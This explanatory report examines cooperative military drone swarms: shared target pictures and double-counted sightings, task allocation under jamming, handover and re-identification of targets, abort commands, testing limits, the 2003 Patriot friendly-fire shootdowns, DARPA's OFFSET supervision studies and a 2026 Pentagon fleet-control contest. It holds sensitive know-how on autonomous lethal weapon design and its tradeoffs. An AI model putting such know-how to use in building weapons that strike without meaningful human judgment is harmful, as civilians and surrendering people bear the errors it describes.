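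By the end of 2025 NAVAIR was using other software to test cooperation between aircraft. Military Embedded Systems reported that on 11 December two of NAVAIR's jet-powered target drones flew under Hivemind, software from the American company Shield AI. A virtual F/A-18 fighter directed them against two simulated adversaries. NAVAIR (2026) said the test advanced its use of a government reference architecture, a set of common interfaces meant to make autonomy software easier to put on different aircraft. CODE's developers also wanted their software to move between aircraft, but this shared aim does not prove that the newer systems contain any of CODE.

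In January 2026 GA-ASI (2026) announced that an Avenger running the latest government reference software had intercepted a piloted aircraft. This filled part of the gap left by CODE's virtual targets, since the Avenger used its own sensors against a real opponent. However, an aircraft in open sky is much easier to pick out than a vehicle among trees, and no searcher handed over a ground target to a hunter in the demonstration.

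## What searchers and hunters need in order to work together

Russell's 2015 list of components covered what a single machine needs, such as perception, navigation and planning. A group that splits searching from striking needs more, because its aircraft have to rely on one another. They need to maintain a shared picture of what they have seen, tell whether two reports describe the same object, allocate tasks, hand targets over from searcher to hunter, and identify each target again before attacking. They also have to avoid accidentally attacking the same target twice, assess the result, stay within limits of area and time, and stop when ordered to. Any of these functions can fail even when every aircraft is working properly. CODE's tests exercised several of them, though only with simulated targets.

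### A shared picture

The shared picture is a record of where the group has looked and what it found there. Every entry needs a time, because entries go out of date. If a searcher passes over an empty field at ten o'clock and a lorry parks there five minutes later, the record still shows an empty field. Lost messages make the drones' copies of the record differ, so some drones may plan without a tank that others have recorded.

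Before adding a report to the picture, the software has to decide whether the object is new. Comparing positions is often enough for parked vehicles, but not for moving ones, because a vehicle travelling at 10 metres a second covers 300 metres in the 30 seconds between two reports. Matching reports becomes much harder when there are several vehicles. If two drones each report three vehicles, there are six ways to pair the reports, or 34 if either drone may have missed some. If each reports ten and neither has missed any, there are 3.6 million. Software can discard most of these pairings as implausible, but many plausible ones remain when the vehicles are similar lorries in a column.

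A wrong pairing can also undermine the second look, which greatly reduced wrong attacks in Dunkel's simulations. Suppose a searcher labels a tractor as a tank, and a second drone goes to check but looks at a real tank 50 metres away and correctly reports a tank. If the software files both reports under one object, it counts the second as confirmation of the first, even though no drone has looked at the tractor again.

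### How a wrong label gains authority

In the earlier example of the tank and the tractor, a drone that received one sighting by two routes raised its estimate from 70 to 84 percent. The sighting can be relayed again, and each time the software counts it as new evidence, it multiplies the odds by 7:3. The estimate reaches 93 percent after three counts, 97 after four, and nearly 99 after five. A group whose rule is to attack at 95 percent would therefore attack after counting one doubtful picture four times.

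*State Estimation* (2026) works through the smallest case, in which two members of a network pass a single measurement back and forth. Each member's calculated uncertainty shrinks towards zero even though no new data arrive, much as people come to accept a rumour as true when it is repeated.

The inflated figure does the most harm when a hunter arrives and takes its own look. Suppose the object is a tractor, and the hunter's camera image favours "tractor" by three to one. Combined with the original odds of 7:3 in favour of "tank", the image gives odds of 7:9, or a 44 percent chance of a tank, and the hunter holds off. Combined with the odds of about 69:1 after five counts, the same image gives odds of 23:1, or a 96 percent chance of a tank, and the hunter attacks.

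There is a correct way to combine two members' estimates, which Funk, Dagan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Structure for Optimal Multi-Agent Bayesian Decentralized Estimation*, set out. The software multiplies the two estimates and divides by whatever they have in common:

combined estimate ∝ (A's estimate × B's estimate) / estimate from the data they share

If B's estimate consists entirely of A's report, the calculation is 7:3 times 7:3 divided by 7:3, which correctly gives 7:3. But it is hard to know what the two estimates share. Labelling each report with its origin works in a small group, but Funk and colleagues point out that this becomes cumbersome in large networks. The usual alternative is to combine estimates cautiously enough that the result is safe however much they overlap, but this wastes evidence that was independent. In a simulation with 16 members and 20 targets, their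 method, which used what was known about that independence, had errors a third smaller than the standard cautious method.

Simulation also suggests that measuring how well the group agrees would not reveal the problem. In *The Cost of Consensus* (Farr, Cruickshank and colleagues, 2026), four simulated searchers looked for one hidden target on a grid of 2,500 cells. A lone searcher could see at most about 40 percent of the grid in the time allowed, so communication mattered. Searchers that shared several likely cells, with a probability for each, succeeded much more often than those that shared only their best guess. But when they shared these summaries at every step, they tended to converge on the same wrong cell. Standard measures of coordination, such as how far the searchers' estimates differ, looked excellent in these cases.

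In the simulation, the remedy was for searchers to transmit only when their uncertainty had changed substantially. This cut messages by more than 98 percent and produced the fewest shared errors. The searchers' errors were about the target's location, whereas mislabelling a tractor is an error about identity, so the figures don't carry over directly. The same mechanism still applies, because it requires only that members keep feeding one another's conclusions back into their own.

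Tracking which reports share a source can't correct a mistake that several drones each make because they run identical software. Their observations are separate, so there is no duplicated information to remove. An operator who sees five matching reports can't tell whether the drones made five correct identifications, made the same mistake five times, or repeated one sighting, unless the display shows where each report came from and the operator has time to look.

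### Who gets which job

Scharre's *Commanding the Swarm* (War on the Rocks, 2015) describes four ways to coordinate a swarm. A central planner can assign every task, squad leaders can control small groups under a higher controller, the members can decide together by voting or auction, or each member can react to its neighbours, as birds in a flock do. For task allocation, the main choice is between the planner and the auction.

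A central planner receives each member's position and sightings, works out a good assignment for the whole group and sends out the orders. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli compare this to air traffic control, except that in a swarm the planner is usually one of the drones. In an auction, no member needs to have all the information. A searcher announces a target, each hunter replies with a bid, such as its distance from the target, and the best bid wins.

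Suppose two hunters are on a straight road, one at kilometre 0 and the other at kilometre 3, with targets at kilometres 2 and 5. If the nearer target is auctioned first, the second hunter wins it because it is only one kilometre away. The first hunter then has to fly five kilometres to the other target. A planner would send the first hunter to the near target and the second to the far one, so that each flies two kilometres. More elaborate auctions, in which members bid for several jobs and give some up again, would also find this solution, but they need more messages.

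Late or missing messages degrade both arrangements, but in different ways. If reports arrive late, the planner sends hunters to places the targets have left. If an order goes unacknowledged, the planner can't tell whether the order or the acknowledgement was lost. Sending a second hunter risks attacking the target twice, while waiting risks not attacking it at all. Losing the planner can cripple the group. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe a remedy in which another drone takes over, such as the one with the lowest tail number or the greatest altitude. But a drone that stops hearing from the planner can't tell whether the planner was destroyed or the link was jammed. If the link was only jammed and the drone takes over, the group has two planners giving conflicting orders.

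In an auction without a planner, two hunters can each record themselves as the winner if a bid is missing. The group may also never reach agreement, because every late message reopens a decision the others had already made.

Lott and Honary (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, measured how lost messages affect planning among general-purpose robots. Four simulated robots had to divide ten known locations among themselves before setting off. A plan counted as stable if it gave every location to exactly one robot and then stayed the same through repeated checks. With perfect communication, four of the five methods tested reached a stable plan in at least 98 of 100 trials, and the fifth did so in 70. With half of the messages missing, two methods reached a stable plan in every trial, but the other three did so in only 9, 4 and 3 trials.

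The two successful methods are adequate for some purposes, but they worked because each robot could predict what the others would do. In one of them, the robots exchanged no bids. They all had the full list of locations from the start, so each ran the same calculation on the same information and got the same answer. Searchers and hunters would have to build that list during the mission from sensor reports sent over the same unreliable links, and two drones with different lists would calculate different plans. Allocating tasks this way would therefore require the drones to keep their lists consistent, which is the harder problem.

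Drones can also coordinate without messages, only by watching one another. Scharre noted that such swarms are immune to direct jamming of their communications, though their specific actions may be hard to predict. Watching works well for spacing and direction. It is less useful for choosing between two tanks parked side by side, because other drones cannot tell from a hunter's flight path which tank it is heading for until very late.

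### Handover and renewed identification

If a searcher reports a vehicle moving at 10 metres a second (36 kilometres an hour) and the hunter arrives 60 seconds later, the vehicle may be anywhere within 600 metres of the reported point, an area of about 1.1 square kilometres, unless a drone has watched it in the meantime. An error of 20 metres in the reported position would add only about 7 percent to this area, while a second minute of delay would quadruple it.

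The hunter also has trouble finding the vehicle by searching. If its camera covers a strip 200 metres wide and it flies at 30 metres a second, it inspects 6,000 square metres of ground every second, while the area that might contain the vehicle grows by about 38,000. A vehicle that keeps to a road is easier to find, because the hunter has only 1.2 kilometres of road to check, plus any side roads.

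The searcher can avoid much of this problem by keeping the vehicle in view and sending updates. But it then has to stop searching, and the handover depends on an unbroken link and an unbroken view. If the vehicle spends even a minute under trees, the problem returns. Even with a perfect track, the searcher's and hunter's images of the vehicle may have little in common, because the searcher sees it from high above and the hunter sees it from low down and ahead.

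The hunter therefore has to identify the vehicle again, checking both that it is a tank and that it is the same tank the searcher reported. Automatic target recognition can do only the first. If the area contains three tanks of the same model, all three match equally well, and if the target is a military lorry built on a civilian chassis, some of the matches may be civilian vehicles.

This matters for human control as well as for accuracy. Suppose an operator sees the searcher's picture of a vehicle and approves an attack on it, but the hunter attacks another vehicle of the same type. No person has selected that target, so, as with the scattered tanks, a semi-autonomous weapon has become autonomous mid-mission, perhaps without anyone finding out.

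Even the right vehicle may no longer be a proper target when the hunter reaches it. In a minute it can pull up beside a bus, or its crew can climb out with their hands raised. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that the recognition systems of 2017 could not detect whether civilians surrounded a target or whether it had surrendered. The only exception they knew of was a South Korean sentry gun, since retired, that could recognise raised arms. If the scene changes in these ways after a person approves the attack, the hunter's software cannot reassess whether to go ahead.

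Crewed aircraft face the same problem, and the US military has a procedure for it called strike coordination and reconnaissance. One fighter searches a set area and finds targets for a designated strike aircraft. If the strike pilot sees two lorries where the report mentioned one, the crews can talk about what they see until they agree or give up. Two drones can exchange only the kinds of information their designers provided for, and a position with a class label gives them little to help resolve such a mismatch.

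### Double attacks and damage assessment

Hunters have to claim their targets and respect each other's claims to prevent accidental double attacks. A claim has to expire, because the enemy may shoot the hunter down on its way. If it expires too early, a second hunter attacks a target that the first is about to hit, and if it expires too late, the target escapes. No time limit is right in every case, because the other hunters can't tell whether a silent hunter has been destroyed or only jammed.

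Lott and Honary also counted repeat visits in simulated missions where robots travelled to the ten locations while messages were lost. When they set the methods to minimise the group's total travel, the averages ranged from about 1.2 to 3.4 repeat visits per mission. A delivery robot that repeats a visit wastes a trip, but an expendable hunter is destroyed needlessly and may also strike people who have come to help the wounded.

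Some second attacks are deliberate, as in Gillen's simulations, so a group needs to determine whether the first attack worked. Losing the attacker's signal isn't enough to confirm this, because transmissions stop whether the drone hits the target or a tree. Another drone has to observe the target vehicle, which smoke may hide for some time.

The assessment is also the group's last chance to discover that it attacked the wrong object. A drone running the program that mistook the tractor for a tank may well repeat the mistake when it inspects the wreck, and record a destroyed tank. The false success then enters the shared picture and later the commander's report. People looking at the images, or someone on the ground, would be more likely to catch the error.

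### Limits of area and time

All military operations have limits in space and time, which according to Ekelhof and Persi Paoli are meant to prevent duplicated effort and attacks on friendly forces. For swarms, these limits may also be one of the few practical forms of control. When the Perdix team prepared its tests, officials asked for a flight plan for each drone. The drones chose their paths in flight, so no such plan could exist, and the planners had to learn to approve a "box" of airspace instead.

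Restricting an autonomous weapon to a set area and time also limits how much its user has to judge. Someone who knows that a valley is empty of civilians at noon knows little about the next valley, or about the same valley at six. The original LOCAAS had a crude time limit in its fuel supply. According to *Scaling up wide-area-search-munition teams* (Sycara and Scerri, 2009), it flew its programmed search pattern "until it located a target or ran out of fuel", and had an endurance of up to 30 minutes.

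A drone can keep to an area limit only as accurately as it knows its own position. If its position estimate drifts by 1 percent of the distance flown, as the Pennsylvania quadcopter's did in the laboratory, a drone that has flown ten kilometres may be 100 metres outside its box while its software places it inside. A vehicle that a searcher reports inside the box may also have left it by the time the hunter arrives. The limit therefore protects people outside the box only if the hunter checks it again at the moment of attack and breaks off if the vehicle has left.

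### A way to stop

Commands need to be able to call off an attack after launch, for example if a ceasefire begins or they learn that the supposed tanks are farm vehicles. This is straightforward with one weapon and a working link, but in a group the order has to reach every member. If each of 20 drones has a 95 percent chance of receiving it, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 receive it is only 36 percent, and on average one drone continues the attack. Repeating the order helps against random losses, but much less against jamming, which may block every repetition.

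The designer can reverse the default, so that a drone may attack only while it keeps receiving permission and must stop if the link fails. This is much safer, but it gives up the ability to attack in denied environments, which is one of the two main reasons armed forces want autonomous swarms. A compromise is to let permission last for a fixed time after the link fails. Nobody can intervene during that time, so people have to decide how long they are willing to go without control, which engineering tests cannot determine.

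Decentralised swarms make the dilemma worse. Scharre counted it as an advantage that an enemy cannot cripple or hijack a whole swarm that has no central controller, but its owner also cannot stop it by switching off one member. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli's open research questions include how long people should trust a swarm to operate when they cannot intervene, and how they could tell that someone had hacked or jammed it.

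### Why the steps do not fail independently

A mission includes six steps: finding the vehicle, labelling it correctly, getting the report to the group, assigning a hunter, finding the vehicle again and hitting it. If each step succeeds 95 percent of the time and failures are independent, all six succeed in 74 percent of missions (0.95 to the sixth power). For all six to succeed in 95 percent of missions, each step would have to succeed about 99.1 percent of the time.

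In real missions, the steps share causes of failure. Suppose half the missions take place in clear weather, when each step succeeds 99 percent of the time, and half in fog, when each succeeds 91 percent of the time. Each step still succeeds 95 percent of the time on average, but the whole chain succeeds in 94 percent of the clear missions and 57 percent of the foggy ones, or 75 percent overall. That total is almost the same as before, but a commander who relies on it will expect far too much in fog.

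An enemy can deliberately cause several failures at once. A good decoy fools both the searcher and the hunter, and jamming interferes with the report, the assignment and the order to stop. Boulanin and Verbruggen considered operating against an intelligent adversary much more complex than carrying out the mission itself.

A hunter sent after a mislabelled tractor may still hit it, so the 26 percent of missions that fail include some that end with no attack and others that end with an attack on the wrong object. A single percentage doesn't show how many failures are of each kind, a difference that matters most to people living in the area.

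Unlike a single weapon, a group can try again. If the attempts were independent, at least one of two would succeed 93 percent of the time. But the group has to reliably detect that the first attempt failed, and the cause of the failure has to be gone. A second hunter sent into the same fog with the same software will often fail in the same way.

### What existed in the mid-2010s

The table gives each function the strictest of three labels that applied to it between 2014 and 2016. "Fielded" means that armed forces had it in service, "flown" means that real aircraft demonstrated it, and "simulated" means that it existed only in computer models.

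| Requirement | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shared picture | Fielded in a primitive form | Deployed systems exchanged sensor data and target information |
| Matching reports to objects | Simulated at most | Gillen's model assumed perfect matching; CODE merged tracks in flight only later |
| Task allocation | Flown for surveillance, simulated for attacks | Perdix drones divided a patrol among themselves |
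| Handover to a hunter | Fielded between crews, in development between drones | Strike coordination by fighter pilots; a British research project |
| Renewed identification | Flown by single weapons, simulated for a second aircraft | LOCAAS tests; Dunkel's model |
| Avoiding double attacks | Simulated | The LOCAAS studies modelled shared attacks |
| Assessing the result | Fielded with people judging the images, absent as a swarm function | Drone crews; CODE's software assessed simulated strikes only later |
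| Limits of area and time | Fielded for crewed aircraft, flown by a swarm | Search boxes for fighters; the Perdix "box" |
| A way to stop | Flown with a working link, absent without one | An operator redirected LOCAAS in 2005 and the Naval Postgraduate School landed a stray aircraft by hand |

"Absent" here means absent from published work, and secret programmes may have gone further, but the pattern is fairly clear. The fielded functions either involved people or passed data between systems that, as Boulanin and Verbruggen put it, each pursued their own goals. The evidence that two drones could agree about an object on the ground came from simulations, which often assumed that agreement. Russell said the components only had to be combined, but his list omits the functions needed to combine them.

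A US Navy exercise and a British research project came closest to this kind of cooperation in practice. In the 2016 exercise, boats worked together to identify, surround and harass a vessel playing the enemy, with little human supervision. They did not attack it, and a vessel on open water is much easier to track than a lorry among trees. The British project, sponsored by the defence ministry's research laboratory, aimed to develop the handover itself, with a larger drone acting as the central authority, identifying a target and passing it to a very small drone. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe that objective but give no results from flights.

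## Testing and supervising weapons that act for themselves, from Patriot to OFFSET

Where armed forces had combined searching and striking by 2016, people still checked the targets and could call off an attack. A swarm with more freedom would depend on testing before it entered service and on a supervisor who could intervene during the mission. Both safeguards failed in the Iraq war of 2003, when Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, shot down two allied aircraft. Patriot is a useful comparison for drone swarms, despite being a different kind of weapon, because its software classified targets in combat under human supervision and the official inquiries explain in some detail why the supervisors did not catch its mistakes.

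### Patriot in 2003

A Patriot battery tracks objects by radar, and its software labels each one by type, such as aircraft or ballistic missile. The US Army has used the system since the early 1980s. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who first worked with it in the late 1970s, wrote in a 2017 CNAS essay that it has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode. He counted it among the Pentagon's first weapons able to apply lethal force with little direct human oversight.

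In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado returning from Iraq began its descent towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on a radar, as Harpy does) coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, traces the wrong label to the classification criteria in Patriot's software. These were very broad because they were based on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the descending Tornado fitted them. The inquiry board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

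The battery did make one check, using identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a ground station sends a radio query and a friendly aircraft answers automatically. The Tornado did not answer because its IFF equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power, that the cockpit did not display. Patriot's software already treated silence as one sign of a hostile missile, so the check added little. The same fault had contributed to the label and then seemed to confirm it. Searchers make a similar mistake when they count one sighting twice.

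The battery could also have checked for the unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used, but it had not loaded the codes. The board thought poor communications might have contributed. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. A wider view of the air traffic would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado.

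The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that the software fired by itself. The word probably has the same meaning in an Army briefing that urged commanders to avoid "autonomous fire units" (Government Executive, *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003). The briefing also recommended operating Patriot manually.

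According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the American investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules but listed the rules themselves among the contributory factors.

In the other shootdown, Patriot's software misclassified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and the pilot died. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by American batteries. Nine were successful engagements of ballistic missiles, and the other two, or 18 percent, were fatal shootdowns of friendly aircraft.

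Yet the errors were extremely rare relative to the traffic. The Defense Science Board (2005) reports about 41,000 coalition flights and 60 Patriot units. If every flight had passed every unit once, there would have been 2.46 million chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile, and two of them ended in a shootdown. An error rate below one in a million would look excellent in a test programme. The share of wrong attacks was still high because there were only nine real missiles to shoot at. Similarly, a munition searching among 100 similar vehicles can identify nearly all of them correctly and still waste most of its attacks.

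### A supervisor who can only object

Hawley's team studied the shootdowns at the request of a general worried about operators' "absolute trust in automation". They found that earlier tests had shown the software could mislabel what it tracked. The developers had not fully corrected this in later versions, and the warnings had not reached the people who trained the crews. Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they practised set routines more than confusing situations. The Army's board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

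Psychologists call unwarranted reliance on a machine's advice "automation bias." Hawley puts little of the blame on the operators, who did what the Army had taught them. Over two decades, as designers added automation, the operators' job had gradually changed from running the system to watching it. The Army did not change its training to match, and it tended to put inexperienced soldiers in key positions.

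In the Tornado case the Patriot crew launched the missile themselves, so there was formally a human in the loop. If they had hesitated, the missile would have stayed in its launcher, and the British board thought that the software would probably have relabelled the Tornado as its flight path changed. A supervisor who can only veto an attack is in a weaker position, because the attack goes ahead if they hesitate.

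A supervisor also needs independent information that could show the machine is wrong. The Patriot crew had a minute to decide, which is longer than an operator watching twenty drones may get, but nearly everything they knew came from the same system that had classified the aircraft. A second camera, a call to headquarters or a working friend-or-foe signal might have given them a reason to wait. Without new information from outside the system, more time would have helped only because the aircraft was about to change course.

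The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control, and noted that this would require new software, displays and training. Hawley held that soldiers had to make the decisions themselves, and that pressing the button to accept the machine's recommendation without question did not count. Under either remedy, operators would still have to decide quickly. The Defense Science Board accepted that a largely automatic system would be necessary against heavy missile attacks, and a commander who expects such an attack has good reason to choose the automatic mode. But that mode was poorly suited to the 2003 war, which involved few missiles and a great many friendly aircraft.

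### Why a group is harder to test

Testers found Patriot's classification problem before the war, but they may never see a cooperative swarm's worst problem, because a group can get into far more situations than a single weapon. Suppose a drone can be flying to the area, searching, checking an object, attacking or returning. One drone then has five possible states, and ten drones have nearly 9.8 million combinations of states (5 to the tenth power). If the drones were interchangeable, only 1,001 of these would be distinct, but searchers differ from hunters, and individual drones differ in fuel, position and the messages they have received. Ten drones also form 45 pairs, and since each pair may or may not be in radio contact, there are about 35 trillion possible patterns of working links. Weather, terrain and the enemy's behaviour add more situations.

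Testers can leave out most of these combinations if they know which ones matter, but that is hard to know for a group because some behaviour arises only when the members interact. Cheney and King (2020) give a small example in *Development, Test, and Evaluation of Autonomous Unmanned Aerial Systems*, a thesis from the institute where Gillen and Dunkel had studied search munitions. They simulated a search by one aircraft and by two, with three levels of cooperation. At the lowest level, the aircraft divided the area and each checked its own finds. At the highest, as soon as one aircraft found a possible target, the other went to confirm it.

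Each aircraft calculated how useful it would be to leave its search and confirm a target. The score was higher if the aircraft was close to the target, had plenty of fuel or had finished searching, and the aircraft went if the score passed a threshold. Each part of this rule makes sense, but in a run with three aircraft, the rule gave too much weight to distance and the threshold was too low, so aircraft immediately confirmed targets they had just found themselves. This removed the check by a second aircraft, which had prevented so many wrong attacks in Dunkel's simulations. Every aircraft was still following its instructions, and a tester who counted only confirmed targets would not have noticed the problem.

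Cheney and King then changed the rule to discourage confirmation during the search. The aircraft finished searching before dividing up the targets, which they did fairly efficiently. That would work for parked vehicles, but a moving one could be far away by the time the search ended.

The thesis names "infinite test spaces" as one reason the Air Force has had trouble fielding such systems. Cheney and King used a standard method to reduce the number of tests. Testers choose a low, a middle and a high value for each factor, such as the number of false targets, and run only a selection of the combinations. With five factors, this design needs 43 combinations instead of 243. The testers then fit a smooth surface to the results and use it to predict the results of the untested combinations. The method works well when performance changes gradually, but if a threshold in the software makes behaviour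 change suddenly, the failure may lie between two tested points, and the surface will not show it.

Recognition software that has learned from examples is even harder to test. The British board could examine Patriot's classification criteria and conclude that they were too broad, but a neural network has no such list to examine. A typical network assigns any picture to one of the classes it has learned, and may do so with high confidence even when the picture resembles nothing in its training data. Testers can't collect every object that a battlefield might contain, and an enemy will look for the ones they left out. In a group, a searcher can also pass a wrong label to a hunter, and testers can't rely on agreement among the drones to rule this out.

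### What 300 clean trials establish

Even a test programme that covers the right situations may need an impractical number of trials. Suppose a weapon attacks the wrong object in a fraction *p* of its missions. The chance that *n* independent missions all go well is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, a weapon with *np* greater than 3 would produce such a clean record less than 5 percent of the time. After *n* trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about

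3 / *n*

Testers who run 300 trials without a failure can exclude only failure rates above 1 percent. If one trial fails, they need about 474 trials to exclude the same rates. If a swarm sends out 20 hunters and each has an independent 1 percent chance of attacking the wrong object, at least one of them will do so in 18 percent of missions. To exclude failure rates above one in 10,000, testers need 30,000 trials without a failure.

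Patriot shot down one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 coalition flights. To rule out a rate that high before the war, testers would have needed about 61,500 flights without a shootdown. That is 1.5 times as many flights as the coalition flew in a month of fighting.

These figures assume that the trials are independent. If a drone makes 300 passes over the same ten lorries, its software may recognise each lorry every time for the same reason. The passes could then provide little more evidence than ten trials, which exclude only failure rates above 26 percent. The limit also applies only to the conditions tested. Three hundred flights without a failure over a desert range in summer provide very little evidence about how the drone would perform in a snow-covered village. After any change to the recognition software, the count of recognition trials must start again from zero.

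Simulation can supply 30,000 runs cheaply, and it may be the only practical way to test so many cases of task allocation. It can reveal only the kinds of failure it allows for, though. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing, but 30,000 live trials would be unaffordable. Testers therefore have to combine simulation with a smaller number of live flights, and use those flights to test the situations where the simulation is most likely to be wrong.

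### One commander and a hundred robots

If tests can't rule out rare failures, more depends on the supervisor. From 2017 to 2021 DARPA's OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics programme (OFFSET) studied how a small infantry unit could use up to 250 air and ground robots in a city. Northrop Grumman and Raytheon BBN each built a system from small commercial robots. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) describes six field experiments. In the last, at Fort Campbell in Tennessee, the two teams together used more than 300 robots.

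*Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) reports that Raytheon's team had intended to bring at least 250 real robots to the final experiment but had a fleet of 183, of which 139 were aircraft. One person controlled 130 real drones and 30 simulated ones, according to C4ISRNET's *Contractors demonstrate single-user drone swarm at DARPA experiment*.

That person still needed other people, and *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) lists five roles in one OFFSET team: commander, operator, "swarm health engineer", operations officer and field support staff. The commander set the objectives and revised the plan, while the operator commanded the robots directly.

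In Raytheon's system, the commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town. Like the Perdix operators, the commander called a play, meaning a plan prepared before the mission. A central program then picked nearby robots with suitable equipment. The robots planned their own routes, and an aircraft with a low battery could request a replacement. Because the central program assigned the jobs, the system was closer to central planning than to a leaderless swarm. It also depended on a radio network that needed a clear line to the base station, so robots regularly lost contact among the buildings.

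Julie Adams of Oregon State University and two colleagues measured the workload of the two people who took turns commanding this swarm in November 2021. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* they answer "Yes!" They used sensors to measure the commanders' mental, speech, hearing and physical load, and modelled their visual load. Of 12,181 usable estimates of overall workload, 3.2 percent were in the overload range.

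Adams also asked the commanders to rate their own workload every ten minutes. In Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, she explains that high workload typically lasted three to five minutes and came at stressful moments, for instance on a day when the wind reached 29 miles an hour, stronger than any the team had flown in before. Workload rose while a commander prepared a play and fell sharply once the commander had issued it. Starting a finished mission plan hardly changed the workload. Afterwards the commanders told her they had never felt unable to continue.

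This is good evidence that a trained person can direct more than a hundred robots outdoors, in wind and with unreliable communications. It is better evidence than a laboratory study could provide, though it rests on two commanders from the team that built the system. The overload averaged 3.2 percent, or just under six minutes of a three-hour mission, but it came when something was going wrong, which is when a commander most needs to notice a bad decision by the software.

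### Directing a swarm and judging its attacks

The robots in OFFSET had to recognise very little. DARPA put AprilTags, printed square codes similar to QR codes, on walls, roofs and boxes. Each represented something such as a hostile person, a non-combatant, an explosive device or a high-value target. A robot read the code and looked up its meaning in a table. Robots could "neutralise" some of the hostile tags over Bluetooth, and some tags could neutralise robots. Because the tags showed who was a combatant, neither the software nor the commander had to work that out from a person's clothes or behaviour.

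OFFSET therefore tested how well a person can direct a swarm by deciding where it should go and what it should do there. Adams said that one person could supervise so many robots because they recovered from problems without help, so the commander did not have to deal with each one even every ten minutes. A person can direct fifty robots with one order, but has to judge each possible target separately, establishing what it is and who is near it before deciding whether to strike.

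If each of 100 drones finds one possible target an hour, and the commander spends a minute on each target, as long as the Patriot crew had, the commander has 100 minutes of work every hour. A commander working alone can keep up only by approving attacks faster than the Patriot crew did or by letting the software decide some of them. A second operator would be enough in this example, but a third or fourth might be needed if the drones reached a village and reported ten vehicles at once.

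Even watching a swarm can become harder when its size changes. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* tested this with 34 online volunteers, who watched flocks of 4 to 24 drones. When the flock shrank by two drones between clips, volunteers tended to rate their workload higher than when it had already been at the smaller size. When it grew slightly, they rated their workload the same or lower. These effects on workload largely disappeared when the size changed by eight or more drones, but accuracy fell when the flock grew and improved when it shrank.

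An attacking swarm shrinks gradually as its hunters destroy themselves, so its operator may feel less relief than one would expect from the number lost. The effects in the experiment were modest, however, and software can easily report a missing drone. The researchers expect operators to spend more of their time assigning tasks and handling new problems, which the experiment did not include.

### The Pentagon's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator

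In January 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) and Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) opened a contest for software that would let one operator command a mixed fleet. *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) lists awards of up to $100 million. The software must turn a commander's spoken, written or touch commands into instructions for vehicles of different makes, without making the commander click through menus or program each machine. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led DAWG, said that the human, "the ethical decision maker", must always understand what the system is doing and why.

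The Pentagon wants to end the need for at least one trained operator per drone, according to Breaking Defense. Companies in its drone swarm competition had to be ready to begin testing within ten days of selection. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* describes five phases over six months, the later ones including finding and engaging targets. It also reports that SpaceX and xAI entered the competition, although Elon Musk had signed the 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons.

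OpenAI has a smaller part. *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that two entrants included an open version of OpenAI's model in their bids, to translate commanders' speech into digital instructions. People familiar with the plan said the model would have no role in operating the swarm or in targeting. A diagram in one bid places OpenAI's software between the human operator and the machines.

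Limiting a language model to translating orders is sensible, but its mistakes can still affect an attack. Suppose a commander orders drones to attack vehicles north of a river except those near a school, and the software drops the exception. Every drone may then follow its instructions correctly and still violate the order. The commander can catch the mistake only if the display shows the translated order and there is time to read it. Testers also have to try many ways of phrasing the same order.

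Evaluators tested the entries live and judged whether each reduced the operator's workload and could integrate different vehicles, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*. The Pentagon plans to publish the results when the contest ends. Low workload is desirable, but a Patriot operator who accepted every label also had a low workload. A better test would insert wrong labels and mistranslated orders during busy missions and count how many the operator caught.

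Six months is also short for measuring rare failures. Ten missions a day for 180 days would make 1,800 trials. Even if all of them succeeded, they would rule out only failure rates above one in 600. Companies that revise their software between phases would have fewer trials of any one version.

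## Group attacks by drones in Ukraine and in the trials of 2025 and 2026

Ukrainian units began using swarm software in combat more than a year before the Pentagon opened its 2026 contest for fleet-control software. Their groups usually have three drones, and most AI-guided drones in Ukraine still attack alone. Trials elsewhere have used larger groups or given the software more freedom, but none is known to have done both.

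### Terminal guidance and the jammed front

The Russian and Ukrainian armies jam radio signals so heavily along the front that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach a target, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. The radio link is especially vulnerable at the end of the flight, when the drone is close to the enemy's jammers and low enough for trees and hills to block its signal. Terminal guidance steers the drone over this last stretch, so it can still finish the attack if it loses the link.

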